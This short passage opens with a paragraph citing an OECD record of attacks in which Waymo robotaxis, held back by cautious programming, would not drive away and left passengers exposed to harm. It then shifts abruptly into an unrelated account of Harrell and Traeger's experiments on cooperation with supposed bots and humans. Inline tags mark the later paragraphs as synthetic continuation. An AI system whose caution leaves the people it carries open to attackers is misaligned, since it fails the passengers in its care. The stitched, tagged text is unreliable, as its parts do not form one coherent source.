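When people exploit a self-driving car's caution, its passengers often bear the loss. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026) describes attacks in which a car's cautious programming kept it from driving away and exposed the people inside to harm. The argument that people matter more than machines does not support giving way in such cases, because yielding to the attacker endangers the passenger.

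People who get used to exploiting machines may also treat each other worse. Harrell and Traeger had their participants play ten more rounds, this time with a real person. Those who had first played with a supposed bot cooperated less with the new partner than those who had first played with a supposed human. In the first experiment, they may have cooperated less because they suspected that the new partner was also a bot, but in the second they were no more suspicious than the other group.

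However, people whose first partner had always cooperated were more cooperative with the next person than people whose first partner had chosen at random. In the second experiment, this benefit disappeared by the third round with the new partner, while the benefit of tit for tat lasted until about the fifth.
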